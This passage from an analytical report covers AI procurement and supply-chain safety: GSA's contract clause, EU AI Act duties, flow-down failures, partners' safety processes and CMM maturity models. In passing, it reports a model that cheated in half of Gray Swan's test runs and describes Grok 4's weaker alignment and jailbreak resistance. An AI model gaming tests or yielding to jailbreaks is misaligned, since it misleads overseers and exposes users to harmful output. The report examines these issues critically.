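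Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, objected over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this. According to a comparison of the June and final texts on Mondaq (2026), the duties now pass to a subcontractor only to the extent that it collects, stores, trains on or otherwise handles government data. The final text still mentions the four roles but no longer defines them, and the companion clauses are gone, possibly permanently.

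Suppose a federal hospital uses GSA to buy the transcription app described earlier, making the app developer the prime contractor. If recordings go to the model developer's servers, the model developer handles government data, and the app developer must pass the duties on to it. The two hospitals whose records went into the fine-tuning never see the government's data, so no duties pass to them. The same goes for Mercor and, if the app developer runs LiteLLM on its own computers, for BerriAI, the start-up that maintains it. The March draft would probably not have covered them either, because they do not provide, operate or license an AI system. Passing duties only to firms that handle the buyer's data makes sense for confidentiality, but it would work less well for safety testing, because a firm that trained a model badly may never handle that data.

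Contractors need not pass down the rules on foreign origin, ownership and control for fully open models or open-source components, but the other duties still apply. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley, defines a fully open model as one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are all open to public inspection. Models with only their weights published get no exception. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, had called the June flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The final definition of a subcontractor seems to resolve most of that complaint, since it excludes developers that post their weights online and never receive government data. The open-model exception probably matters most to companies that host open models on a contractor's behalf.

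### Diligence, attestations and notices

An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it meets a requirement. In June GSA let contractors prove diligence either by passing the clause on or by collecting attestations. The Coalition replied that neither would work, because large model developers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms and do not sign statements for individual customers. It asked GSA to accept security certificates and audit reports that developers already publish. The final clause allows much of this. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors can rely on attestations and on existing material, such as audits and authorisations under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services.

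This is a sensible way to save effort, but it limits what the proof can show. A security audit checks things like who can log in and how the company stores its data. It would not reveal that a model cheats in half of its runs, as one did in Gray Swan's tests.

Contractors must now use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* presents this as a stricter requirement than the one in the June draft. It could equally be weaker, because a contractor that tries hard but is refused may have used its best efforts without completing the check. American courts have interpreted the phrase in different ways, and none has yet interpreted it in this clause.

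The notice rules changed in a similar direction. From the start, GSA wanted 30 days' warning of planned material changes, such as a new supplier. In March it also asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government run a model alongside its successor for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. The Coalition objected that contractors often learn of a change only when the developer publishes release notes. Under the final clause, a contractor whose developer retires a model has five business days from the developer's own notice, and must make best efforts to provide access to the successor. It must also report within seven days a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less truthful. (Security incidents have separate deadlines.)

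The June draft required contractors to report any known lapse within 72 hours, however trivial. The Coalition expected this to swamp officials with useless reports, and GSA limited the duty to material violations that the contractor has actual knowledge of. The change spares contractors a lot of paperwork, but it gives them less reason to look for a supplier's lapses.

### Conflicting terms, refusals and breach

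All three versions override conflicting commercial terms. The final text also overrides terms that a user accepts by clicking or merely by browsing, but it gives way to other law and mandatory government clauses. The override settles conflicts between GSA and the prime contractor. Under the doctrine of privity, it cannot change the contract between the prime contractor and the model developer, because GSA is not a party to that contract.

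The June draft required contractors to keep people from viewing government data during normal operations, but the Coalition pointed out that its members cannot stop a commercial developer from having staff review content. If the developer's terms reserve a right to inspect flagged conversations, the contractor has agreed to a review that it promised GSA it would prevent. The override makes the promise to GSA prevail in any dispute with GSA, but it does not stop the developer from reading the conversations.

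The March draft also gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing a request on the basis of the contractor's or Service Provider's "discretionary policies", though it did not require anyone to retrain a model. A reseller could hardly have ensured that the system complied, since the developer decides what its model refuses. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* notes that Anthropic had objected to a lawful-purpose condition in its dispute with the Pentagon.

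GSA's final clause probably drops the bar on refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA retreated from the lawful-purpose licence in June, and neither FedScoop nor Legal 500 lists a rule on refusals in its account of the final clause. GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so the only evidence is that these accounts don't mention the bar. The contractor must still report a drop in performance, and this duty might apply if a developer made its model refuse many more requests.

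If the contractor breaches the contract, GSA can suspend use of the model at any time, or end the contract for cause and charge the contractor for removing the system. Suppose the order is worth $2 million and the contractor buys model access for $60,000 a year, on standard terms that cap the developer's liability at one year's fees. The removal costs could reach $500,000, which is 25 per cent of the order. Even if the developer caused the breach and paid the full $60,000, the contractor would bear the remaining $440,000. The contractor could recover the $60,000 only if the developer had broken a term in the contract between them.

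### What contractors wanted and what GSA conceded

*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) calls these duties "flow ups", because a small integrator has to impose them on a much larger company. An ordinary subcontractor is hired for a particular government job and accepts the government's terms to get the work. A model developer usually sells the same service to everyone and may not know that a given customer has a federal contract. The alliance concluded that a contractor that does not control the underlying model should not inherit the developer's duties.

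The argument is strong, but the BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. When the BSA predicts that developers will not accept government terms, it is partly predicting its own members' choices. Nvidia also has an interest, since it publishes open-weight models and a rule based on authorship would burden it.

Republican senators Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd raised the same problem in a letter to GSA on 11 June. They objected that prime contractors would be liable for AI subcontractors that had no direct contract with a federal agency. They also cited a new law that restricts which clauses the Pentagon may force into commercial subcontracts, but as the BSA acknowledged, that law does not bind GSA.

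A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop in general terms, in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the agency was using the feedback to cut duplicate burdens, clarify duties and make the clause more workable commercially. In the revised text, GSA narrowed the trigger and the list of suppliers, accepted existing certificates, and capped one large cost, but kept the prime contractor responsible for compliance. Legal 500 warns that contractors remain responsible even when they do not control the model, and advises them to rewrite their supplier agreements. The Coalition said its members could not do this.

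The clause is less than two months old and applies to many existing contracts only once GSA updates them, so it is too early to know whether developers will sign. They might well agree for a large integrator that brings in a lot of federal business. A small firm with one order has little to offer them, so it may just accept the risk.

### The European duty to help the next firm

The EU AI Act addresses the same gap by putting duties directly on the supplier. Article 25(4) covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It requires the provider of such a system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

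GSA's clause passes the buyer's duties to the developer, which can decline them. Article 25(4) instead requires the developer (the supplier) and the firm that must comply (the provider) to agree on what help the supplier will give. A small provider can therefore tell a large supplier that the law requires both of them to reach an agreement. However, the Act does not set the detailed terms, so a supplier with more bargaining power can still offer an agreement with little in it. The European Commission's AI Office may recommend model terms, but nobody has to use them. Article 99(4), as adopted in 2024, also does not include Article 25 among the duties that carry fines, so penalties for a supplier that refuses depend largely on national law. The arrangement is untested because the high-risk rules will not apply before December 2027.

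Article 53 is already in force and applies without a contract. It requires developers of general-purpose models to provide up-to-date documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the size and architecture of the model, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to provide the documentation. Unlike Dunlop's claim against Selfridge, this power does not depend on privity.

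The annex does not require developers to share their safety test results. Developers may also withhold trade secrets, so an integrator could receive a complete set of documents and still not know how often the model fails at the integrator's task.

The EU and the US also treat open models differently. Under Article 53, a developer is exempt from the documentation duty if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless the model poses systemic risk under the Act. It does not have to publish all its training data. GSA reserves the term "fully open" for models whose datasets are also public, so a model could qualify for the European exception but not the American one. Article 25(4) is stricter than Article 53 because it exempts free and open-source tools and components but not general-purpose models, so it seems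 to require a written agreement even from a developer that does not know which firms download its model.

### How standards fade down the tiers

Manufacturers have relied on flow-down for much longer than AI companies, and the results are discouraging. *On the Riskiness of Lower-Tier Suppliers* (2018) and *A More Sustainable Supply Chain* (2020), both by Villena and Gioia, report on the supply networks of three multinationals with a reputation for leading on sustainability, in cars, electronics, and drugs and consumer goods. Each multinational set labour and environmental standards for its direct suppliers and expected them to demand the same from their own suppliers. The research covered nine direct suppliers and 22 lower-tier ones in Mexico, China, Taiwan and the United States.

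The standards seldom passed down the chain as expected. Villena and Gioia found violations at every level, with the greatest risks among the lower-tier firms, which often lacked the staff and expertise to meet the standards and faced little outside pressure to do so. Direct suppliers that had improved their own factories often did not pass the requirements on. The multinationals were partly to blame because they sometimes placed orders too large or too urgent for a supplier to fill within the permitted working hours, and suppliers broke the limit on hours rather than admit that they could not deliver. An AI developer would create the same conflict if it demanded careful checks from a data supplier and then halved the time allowed for delivery.

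The study covered three networks and 31 suppliers, too few to show how common such failures are. But the researchers chose companies that were trying harder than most, so ordinary buyers probably do no better.

A much larger sample comes from a US law that made listed companies investigate whether their products contained minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (Kim and Davis, 2016) analysed the first reports from more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80 per cent said they could not determine which country their minerals came from, and only 1 per cent could certify with confidence that their products were free of conflict minerals. Companies with larger and more dispersed supply chains were less likely to declare their products conflict-free. Most of the companies had to rely on what their suppliers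 told them, and those suppliers had the same difficulty with their own suppliers. Attestations about AI training data could easily be unreliable for the same reason.

Open AI models provide some direct evidence, because many come with licences that restrict certain uses and require anyone who redistributes the model to keep the restrictions. Such a licence is a flow-down that nobody negotiates. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the cases where a model passed into an application, the application's developers dropped the restrictive terms by releasing their work under a more permissive licence. This does not show that anyone misused the model. If the same share were lost at each step, about 42 per cent of the restrictions would survive two steps (0.645² ≈ 0.42).

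Government contractors, who have lawyers and can lose a federal contract, will presumably take more care than volunteers copying a licence. But the manufacturers had lawyers too, and their standards still weakened where the buyer had no contact with the supplier. Villena and Gioia describe companies that had more success by surveying lower-tier suppliers themselves, training direct suppliers to check others, or working with competitors through an industry body.

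The Coalition proposed that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading model developers and publish a list of those that accepted. This would replace many weak negotiations with a few strong ones and give the government its own contract with each developer. GSA instead left the negotiating to its contractors. Even a complete list of developers would not have included the data suppliers and toolmakers further upstream.

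## Choosing whose safety process governs a joint project

A flow-down clause settles which duties a supplier takes on, but partners in a joint project usually have safety processes already. If the maker of the transcription app fine-tunes a model together with the model's developer, the two companies may run different tests, give different people the power to stop a release, and report faults on different deadlines. They can choose between their processes in four main ways:

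- Strictest partner: everyone follows the process of whichever partner demands most.
- Equivalence: each partner keeps its own process if it can show that the process protects people equally well.
- Control of the hazard: the partner best able to prevent a particular harm sets the process for it.
- Common minimum: all partners meet an agreed floor, and any of them may do more.

The strictest-partner rule makes most sense for tasks where one partner's lapse can defeat everyone's precautions, such as keeping patients' recordings secret. It also spares the careful partner from negotiating each precaution. But it can impose tests that are irrelevant to a partner's work, and a small partner that can't afford them may pretend to comply. And if every new precaution at one company automatically binds its partners, they will press that company not to adopt any.

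### When neither partner is stricter

The rule "follow the strictest partner" doesn't settle which process to use when each partner is stricter in a different way. For example, partner A might have to report every incident within 24 hours but not have to give a cause, while partner B has 72 hours but must give one.

The partners could follow both rules by sending a short report on the first day and a full one on the third. If the short report takes 5 hours of staff time and the full one takes 40, the pair might take 43 hours with some reuse, more than either partner spends now. They could also read the combined rule as requiring a single report, including the cause, within 24 hours. Investigators would then have to be on call every night and would sometimes guess the wrong cause.

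More exactly, let S(A) be the set of all ways of working that satisfy A's rules. A is stricter than B only if S(A) lies entirely inside S(B), so that anyone who satisfies A also satisfies B. A company that follows both sets of rules must work within the overlap, and if c is the cost of the cheapest way to comply, then

c(A and B) ≥ max(c(A), c(B))

Sometimes a joint project cannot follow both partners' practices. For example, A may delete recordings after 30 days to protect patients' privacy, while B keeps them for a year so that investigators can use them.

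Published AI safety policies often can't be ranked. Six of them lack at least one of the elements on METR's list, and in 8 of the 15 possible pairs of these six, each policy has an element that the other lacks. For example, Amazon's policy has eight elements and the policy of Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, has seven, but Magic's sets conditions for halting a model's development and Amazon's does not. Policies also cover different hazards. Cohere's policy deals with insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which fall outside OpenAI's three categories of tracked risk.

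Partners can avoid much of this trouble by applying the rule to one task at a time, and only where both processes use the same scale. For example, a seven-day deadline for installing a security patch is stricter than a thirty-day one.

### The World Bank's rule and its exceptions

Pollution limits usually share a scale, and the World Bank Group applies a strictest-partner rule to them. IFC, its private-sector lending arm, publishes environmental, health and safety guidelines that set acceptable levels for things such as air emissions and waste water. If the host country's regulations differ from the guidelines, a project must achieve "whichever is more stringent". For example, if the guideline limit were 50 milligrams of dust per cubic metre and the national limit were 100, the project would have to meet 50.

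In practice, the choice of requirements leaves room for judgement. An older IFC text, reproduced on the Indian website Karmayog, let a project use a less stringent level if its environmental assessment justified the choice in detail and showed that the alternative still protected health and the environment. IFC's *EHS Guidelines Update and Consultation Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that some measures will not apply to a given project, and that the choice depends on the impact assessment and expert opinion. Existing plants may get their own targets and timetables. The agreed measures go into an action plan, and the lender's specialists check that the borrower follows it.

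The World Bank also makes some use of equivalence. One aim of its *ESS1 Assessment and Management of Environmental and Social Risks and Impacts* is to rely on the borrower's national laws and institutions where appropriate, provided they would achieve objectives materially consistent with the Bank's own.

So the borrower faces a strict default and has to argue for any exception. AI partners could copy this fairly easily. A data supplier that thinks a test makes no sense for its work would explain why in writing, and the other partners would accept or reject the reason. But they can't copy the Bank's leverage, which comes from its power to withhold a loan.

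Accepting a partner's safety process as equivalent suits suppliers with many customers. A data firm that serves 20 developers can't run 20 safety processes, and its staff will probably make fewer mistakes with the one they know. But a partner who wants the deal to go ahead often decides whether the two processes are equivalent. Two processes may also be equally good in general while one is worse at preventing the harm that matters in the joint project.

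### Assigning each hazard to a partner

Carmakers have a more detailed way to divide safety work. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, requires a carmaker and a supplier jointly developing a safety-related part to write a development interface agreement. The agreement lists who carries out each safety task and which documents the companies will exchange. Each company also appoints a safety manager, and together they adapt the standard's procedures to the project. The carmaker must also assess the supplier's ability to do the work.

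The carmaker normally analyses what could go wrong in the whole vehicle. It rates each hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could avoid harm. The ratings run from A to D, and the supplier of a D-rated part has to do far more than the supplier of an A-rated part. Neither supplier has to adopt the carmaker's entire process.

Some suppliers develop a standard component for many carmakers before they know which vehicles will use it. ISO 26262 lets them work from written assumptions about the vehicle, which each carmaker must then check against its own design. A developer of general-purpose models is in a similar position. It could tell the app developer that it had tested its model on speech in quiet rooms but not in busy wards, and the app developer would know what was left to test. That list would have gaps, because a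 model's behaviour is much harder to specify than a brake sensor's.

An interface agreement for the transcription app might contain entries like these:

| Safety task | Who sets the process | What that partner hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | Model developer | Results and test conditions for each new version |
| Test transcripts for wrong drug names | App developer | Error counts for each new version |
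| Decide when a doctor must check a summary | Health service | Written limits on use |
| Protect patients' recordings | The strictest partner, for every firm that holds them | Immediate notice of any breach |

The partner that controls a hazard usually knows most about it and can act fastest, which is the best reason to let it set the safety process. In AI, however, several partners often control the same hazard. A developer can retrain the model, a cloud host can filter its answers, and a customer can stop using it. The partner with the most control may also gain the most from an early release. If partners assign only the hazards that are easy to name, nobody is responsible for the rest.

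### What BP and Transocean left out

BP and Transocean made that last mistake. Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 when the well failed in a blowout that killed 11 people. The companies had a bridging document, an agreement that reconciles an operator's safety rules with its contractor's. Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board found that it covered only six matters of personal safety, such as the minimum height at which workers needed fall protection, and did not cover loss of control of the well (Insurance Journal, 2012).

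Both BP and Transocean had better safety processes than the ones they used at Macondo. Transocean had several levels of risk assessment, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), but it did not use the more rigorous ones at Macondo and explained that US regulations did not require them. It had not revised the rig's assessment of major hazards since 2004. BP had designed a new safety management system after an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and meant to extend it to hired rigs through contracts and bridging documents, but it did not do so at Macondo. A 2008 BP presentation had proposed a matrix dividing responsibility for each safety barrier between BP and its contractors, but BP never put it into practice.

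A general promise to follow the stricter partner would probably have changed little, because each company could have pointed to an impressive process that nobody was using on the rig. The agreement needed to specify which process governed each dangerous activity. The drilling contractors' association recommends that a bridging document set out individual and shared responsibilities for each phase of the work, and how the partners will verify that their precautions are effective.

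The Board did offer an argument for strictness. Transocean claimed to reduce risk as far as was reasonably practicable. The Board replied that a company cannot meet that test with a weaker method if it recommends and uses a better one for the same activity elsewhere. The same argument could apply to an AI developer that tests a model thoroughly for one customer and lightly for another.

The blowout had many causes, so no one can know whether a better bridging document would have prevented it. But AI partners could easily repeat the omission by agreeing on passwords and staff training without deciding who can halt a release.

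### Microsoft's arrangements with OpenAI and xAI

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to settle whose safety process would govern by setting up a joint Deployment Safety Board. In October 2023, Microsoft told the British government that the companies had jointly defined capability levels at which the board would review a model before its first release or its use in downstream products (quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*).

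In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to Roose (2024) of the New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, its spokesman Frank Shaw confirmed that Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved it only afterwards. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release. Shaw did not address that complaint in his quoted statement. The New Yorker later reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

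The board had a process for both partners, but Microsoft ran Bing and could release the model to users on its own. A joint board can reliably stop a release only if neither partner can release the model alone, for example because the model will not run in a product until both have approved it electronically. The partners also need to define "release" to include small trials, since users in a trial face the same faults as anyone else.

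With xAI, Microsoft was the more cautious partner. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Microsoft planned to offer it on Azure AI Foundry, where customers rent models from many developers. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) relayed a report by The Verge that red-team tests, which attack a model to expose its faults, had produced "ugly" results. Microsoft therefore began with a private preview for selected customers. Earlier that year, Microsoft had added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek unusually quickly.

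Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* describes a month of joint work with xAI, a series of safety tests, and content filters that Microsoft switched on by default. Microsoft's product page, *Grok 4* (2025), warns customers that the model was less aligned than others Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly. It was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on tests of safety and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. The filters might not cover every kind of harm, so Microsoft told customers to run their own evaluations before deploying the model.

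Microsoft's process governed here because Microsoft, as the host, controlled access to its own platform. It also had the staff to run the process. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. Yet the strict process did not lead to a strict standard for the result, since Microsoft found that the model was worse and sold it anyway, with filters and a frank warning. Unlike a bank with its own testers, a three-person start-up may not be able to do much with that warning.

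### The White House Accord as a common minimum

On 29 September 2026 executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for all AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out the four layers of oversight that each company promised:

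1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

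A common minimum is easier to agree on than any of the other rules because no company has to admit that a competitor's process is better. xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, signed the same list as Anthropic, which came first. The most careful companies can still do more than the minimum. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", so none of them is responsible for a partner's model.

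The drawback is that the signatories agreed on the kinds of oversight but not on how much of each. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. One company could have an auditor examine thousands of agent runs while another has an auditor read its policies, and both could claim to comply. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators said that no standards govern how they work with the companies they assess, so auditors' independence depends largely on private agreement.

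Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum safety requirement for both partners helps because each can rely on the other to meet it. A voluntary promise gives them much less assurance.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce how they will introduce the internal controls, all by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by the same date. None of these deadlines has passed, so it is too early to judge how well the Accord works.

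Its reach is also narrow. Microsoft and Amazon, which host models for many other firms, did not sign, and neither did any data supplier. The text refers to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Crowell & Moring point out that far more companies deploy these models than train them, and that it is unclear whether the deployers will join.

The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could lead to trouble under competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A statute that imposed the same four layers would give companies a firmer legal basis for a common minimum and bind firms that never signed. The Accord leaves legislation for later, saying it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

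### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Without a common minimum standard, a careful company may lose business to a careless one. Some developers have responded by reserving the right to lower their own standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It also promised to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, make it only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

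Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own model would then add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

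Whether that reasoning holds depends on the hazard. If a rival's model already gives anyone the instructions for a weapon, a second model that gives the same instructions may add little risk. Accidents are different because each company's systems can cause their own. If two companies each run a 1 per cent chance a year that their agents will do serious damage, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent, almost double the risk from one company alone.

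Under pressure, a company may well break a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do. These clauses state the condition openly, which is more honest than making a pledge and later dropping it. But the company itself judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing them in full, and it gains commercially if it decides that they are not. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower everyone else's standards.

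An app developer may choose a model because of its maker's safety policy and find a year later that the maker has relaxed the policy in response to a competitor. The contract could fix the version of the policy that applies to the project, or at least require the maker to give notice of changes and let the app developer leave without a penalty.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A customer can also press a developer to relax its safety terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, a condition much like the one in GSA's March draft clause.

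Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February, when the Pentagon's deadline expired, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply chain risk. Formal notice followed in early March. Congress wrote the relevant laws mainly to counter sabotage and spying, and the Pentagon had never publicly applied the label to an American company before. The designation works rather like a flow-down, since contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon.

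The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Existing law and military policy already restrict domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Commanders could not ask a company's permission during an operation, and officials feared that a supplier with objections might alter or withdraw its model.

Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets on their own, and that its staff knew those weaknesses better than any customer did. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from data the government can legally buy. It also denied that it could interfere with a model once the military ran it on classified networks. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. It accepted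 use for lawful purposes but said that its contract and technical safeguards preserved similar limits.

Each side could appeal to the rule that whoever controls the hazard should set the safety process. The Pentagon controls the weapons and the orders, while Anthropic controls the training and knows most about how the model fails. Anthropic has the stronger claim on reliability, which is a technical question, and the Pentagon has the stronger claim on the limits of surveillance, which are usually for legislators and courts to set, although a company is normally free to refuse a sale. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model without calling Anthropic a security risk, and this became important in court.

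The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended Trump's order and the designation under one statute. She found it likely that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to the government's control over military technology during an armed conflict.

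As of April 2026, those rulings shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it sell to other federal agencies. Neither court had made a final decision on whether the Pentagon could lawfully use the label in this way. A contractor with a Claude-based product could not satisfy both its supplier's terms and its customer's, so it had to replace the model or give up the Pentagon work without waiting for a final decision.

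## Maturity models in software and AI

A maturity model is a scale of levels, often five, that describes how established and controlled an organisation's processes are. A company choosing between two suppliers can use one to compare their working practices without reading every manual. The best-known model, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), grew out of the US Air Force's trouble with late software, and several AI scales published in 2025 and 2026 are partly based on it.

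### Seventeen late projects

Watts Humphrey left IBM in 1986 for the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a Pentagon-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The Air Force was unhappy with the institute's work and had sent it a list of ten demands, the first of which was for help in buying software. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*, Humphrey recalls hearing about a study of 17 large software purchases. All had run late, by about 75 per cent on average, so a four-year contract typically took seven years. The 17 were all the large systems that the Air Force division had. Humphrey told the officials that they did not have a selection problem, because every contractor had failed and there was no good one to pick.

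Humphrey proposed looking for the practices that set competent developers apart. The team wanted evidence that each practice went with better results, but hardly anyone had any, so Humphrey relied mainly on what had worked at IBM. Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987), in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*, turned the resulting questions into a scale of five levels. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, set out a fuller model, and in 2002 Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) replaced it, joining the software model with others for engineering. (The Pentagon's later Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification borrows the name but certifies security controls.)

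Suppose the maker of the transcription app tests a new version and finds a wrong drug name in one transcript. Based on the 1987 questions and descriptions, the maker's response would depend on its maturity level, roughly as follows.

| Level | What happens after the failed test |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Whoever notices the error may fix it. Nobody has to record it. |
| 2. Repeatable | The tester files a report and the project team tracks it until someone resolves it. The team then reruns earlier tests in case the repair broke something else. |
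| 3. Defined | Every project follows the same written procedure. Colleagues review the repair under a trained leader, and someone checks that the rerun tests were adequate. |
| 4. Managed | The company had forecast how many errors the version would contain. It compares the forecast with the count and estimates how many errors remain. |
| 5. Optimised | The company works out how its process let the error in, and changes the process to prevent similar ones. |

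Each level of a maturity model depends on the ones below it. For example, a forecast of errors means little if every team counts them differently. In *A Mature View of the CMM*, Curtis compares this to a golf lesson, in which the instructor can't improve a swing until the pupil can repeat it.

### How an appraisal works

Under the 1987 method, the buyer sent its questions to the bidders with the request for proposals. A trained team then spent at least three working days with each bidder. The team went through the questions with staff from several projects, who could answer only yes or no. It asked for evidence to support the most important yes answers. Managers could dispute the findings before the team passed them to the officials advising on the contract.

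To reach Level 2, a contractor had to answer yes to at least 80 per cent of the Level 2 questions and at least 90 per cent of those marked with an asterisk. With 33 questions, 12 of them asterisked, that meant at least 27 yes answers overall, including at least 11 of the 12. A contractor with 31 yes answers therefore stayed at Level 1 if both its noes were on asterisked questions. One with 27 could pass without tracking trouble reports, routinely rerunning old tests or making its subcontractors follow a disciplined process, because none of those questions had an asterisk. Humphrey and colleagues acknowledged that the thresholds were arbitrary.

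They also averaged the levels of the projects the team had examined. A company with one project at Level 1 and another at Level 3 was rated Level 2, so the buyer learned little about the project team it would get. Today's CMMI appraisers check practices against documents and interviews instead of adding up yes answers. A rating lasts three years, and an AI company may replace its models and much of its staff in that time.

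By 1997 the US Navy and Air Force were using assessment scores in contract awards, as Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues (1997) noted. In 1999 the Pentagon made Level 3, or an equivalent, its goal for contractors writing software for its largest programmes. A contractor that fell short had to present a plan and schedule for fixing its weaknesses. The SEI was wary of using the level as a pass mark. According to Curtis, it taught evaluators to compare the bidders' particular strengths and weaknesses, and the resulting risks, without scoring a level.

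The buyer could be the less mature partner, and a disorganised buyer that keeps changing its requirements can ruin a well-run project. An Air Force captain complained in Route Fifty's *AF coders earn 3rd star* (1997) that contractors had too often been at Level 3 when the government was not. At the time, only 15 per cent of the Air Force's own software organisations had reached Level 3, and 4 per cent were at Level 4.

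### Whether higher levels bring better software

The SEI carried out the first national study of the results. Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994), in *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, asked 20 early adopters for data they already had. Thirteen took part, including Motorola, Texas Instruments and an Air Force logistics centre. The other seven dropped out, either because they could not release their data or because their measurements had little to do with the CMM.

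| Result | Median | Range | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in productivity | 35% | 9–67% | 4 |
| Yearly gain in defects found before testing | 22% | 6–25% | 3 |
| Yearly cut in development time | 19% | 15–23% | 2 |
| Yearly cut in defects reported after release | 39% | 10–94% | 5 |
| Value returned per dollar spent | $5.00 | $4.00–8.80 | 5 |

Each median comes from so few organisations that one of them can change it a lot. The second-largest productivity gain, 58 per cent a year, included code reused from earlier work. Without that code, the gain was 28 per cent, and the median for all four organisations drops from 35 to 20 per cent. Herbsleb and colleagues argued that better processes had made the reuse possible. The return per dollar generally accounted for training costs but not indirect costs, such as the time ordinary staff spent putting new procedures into place.

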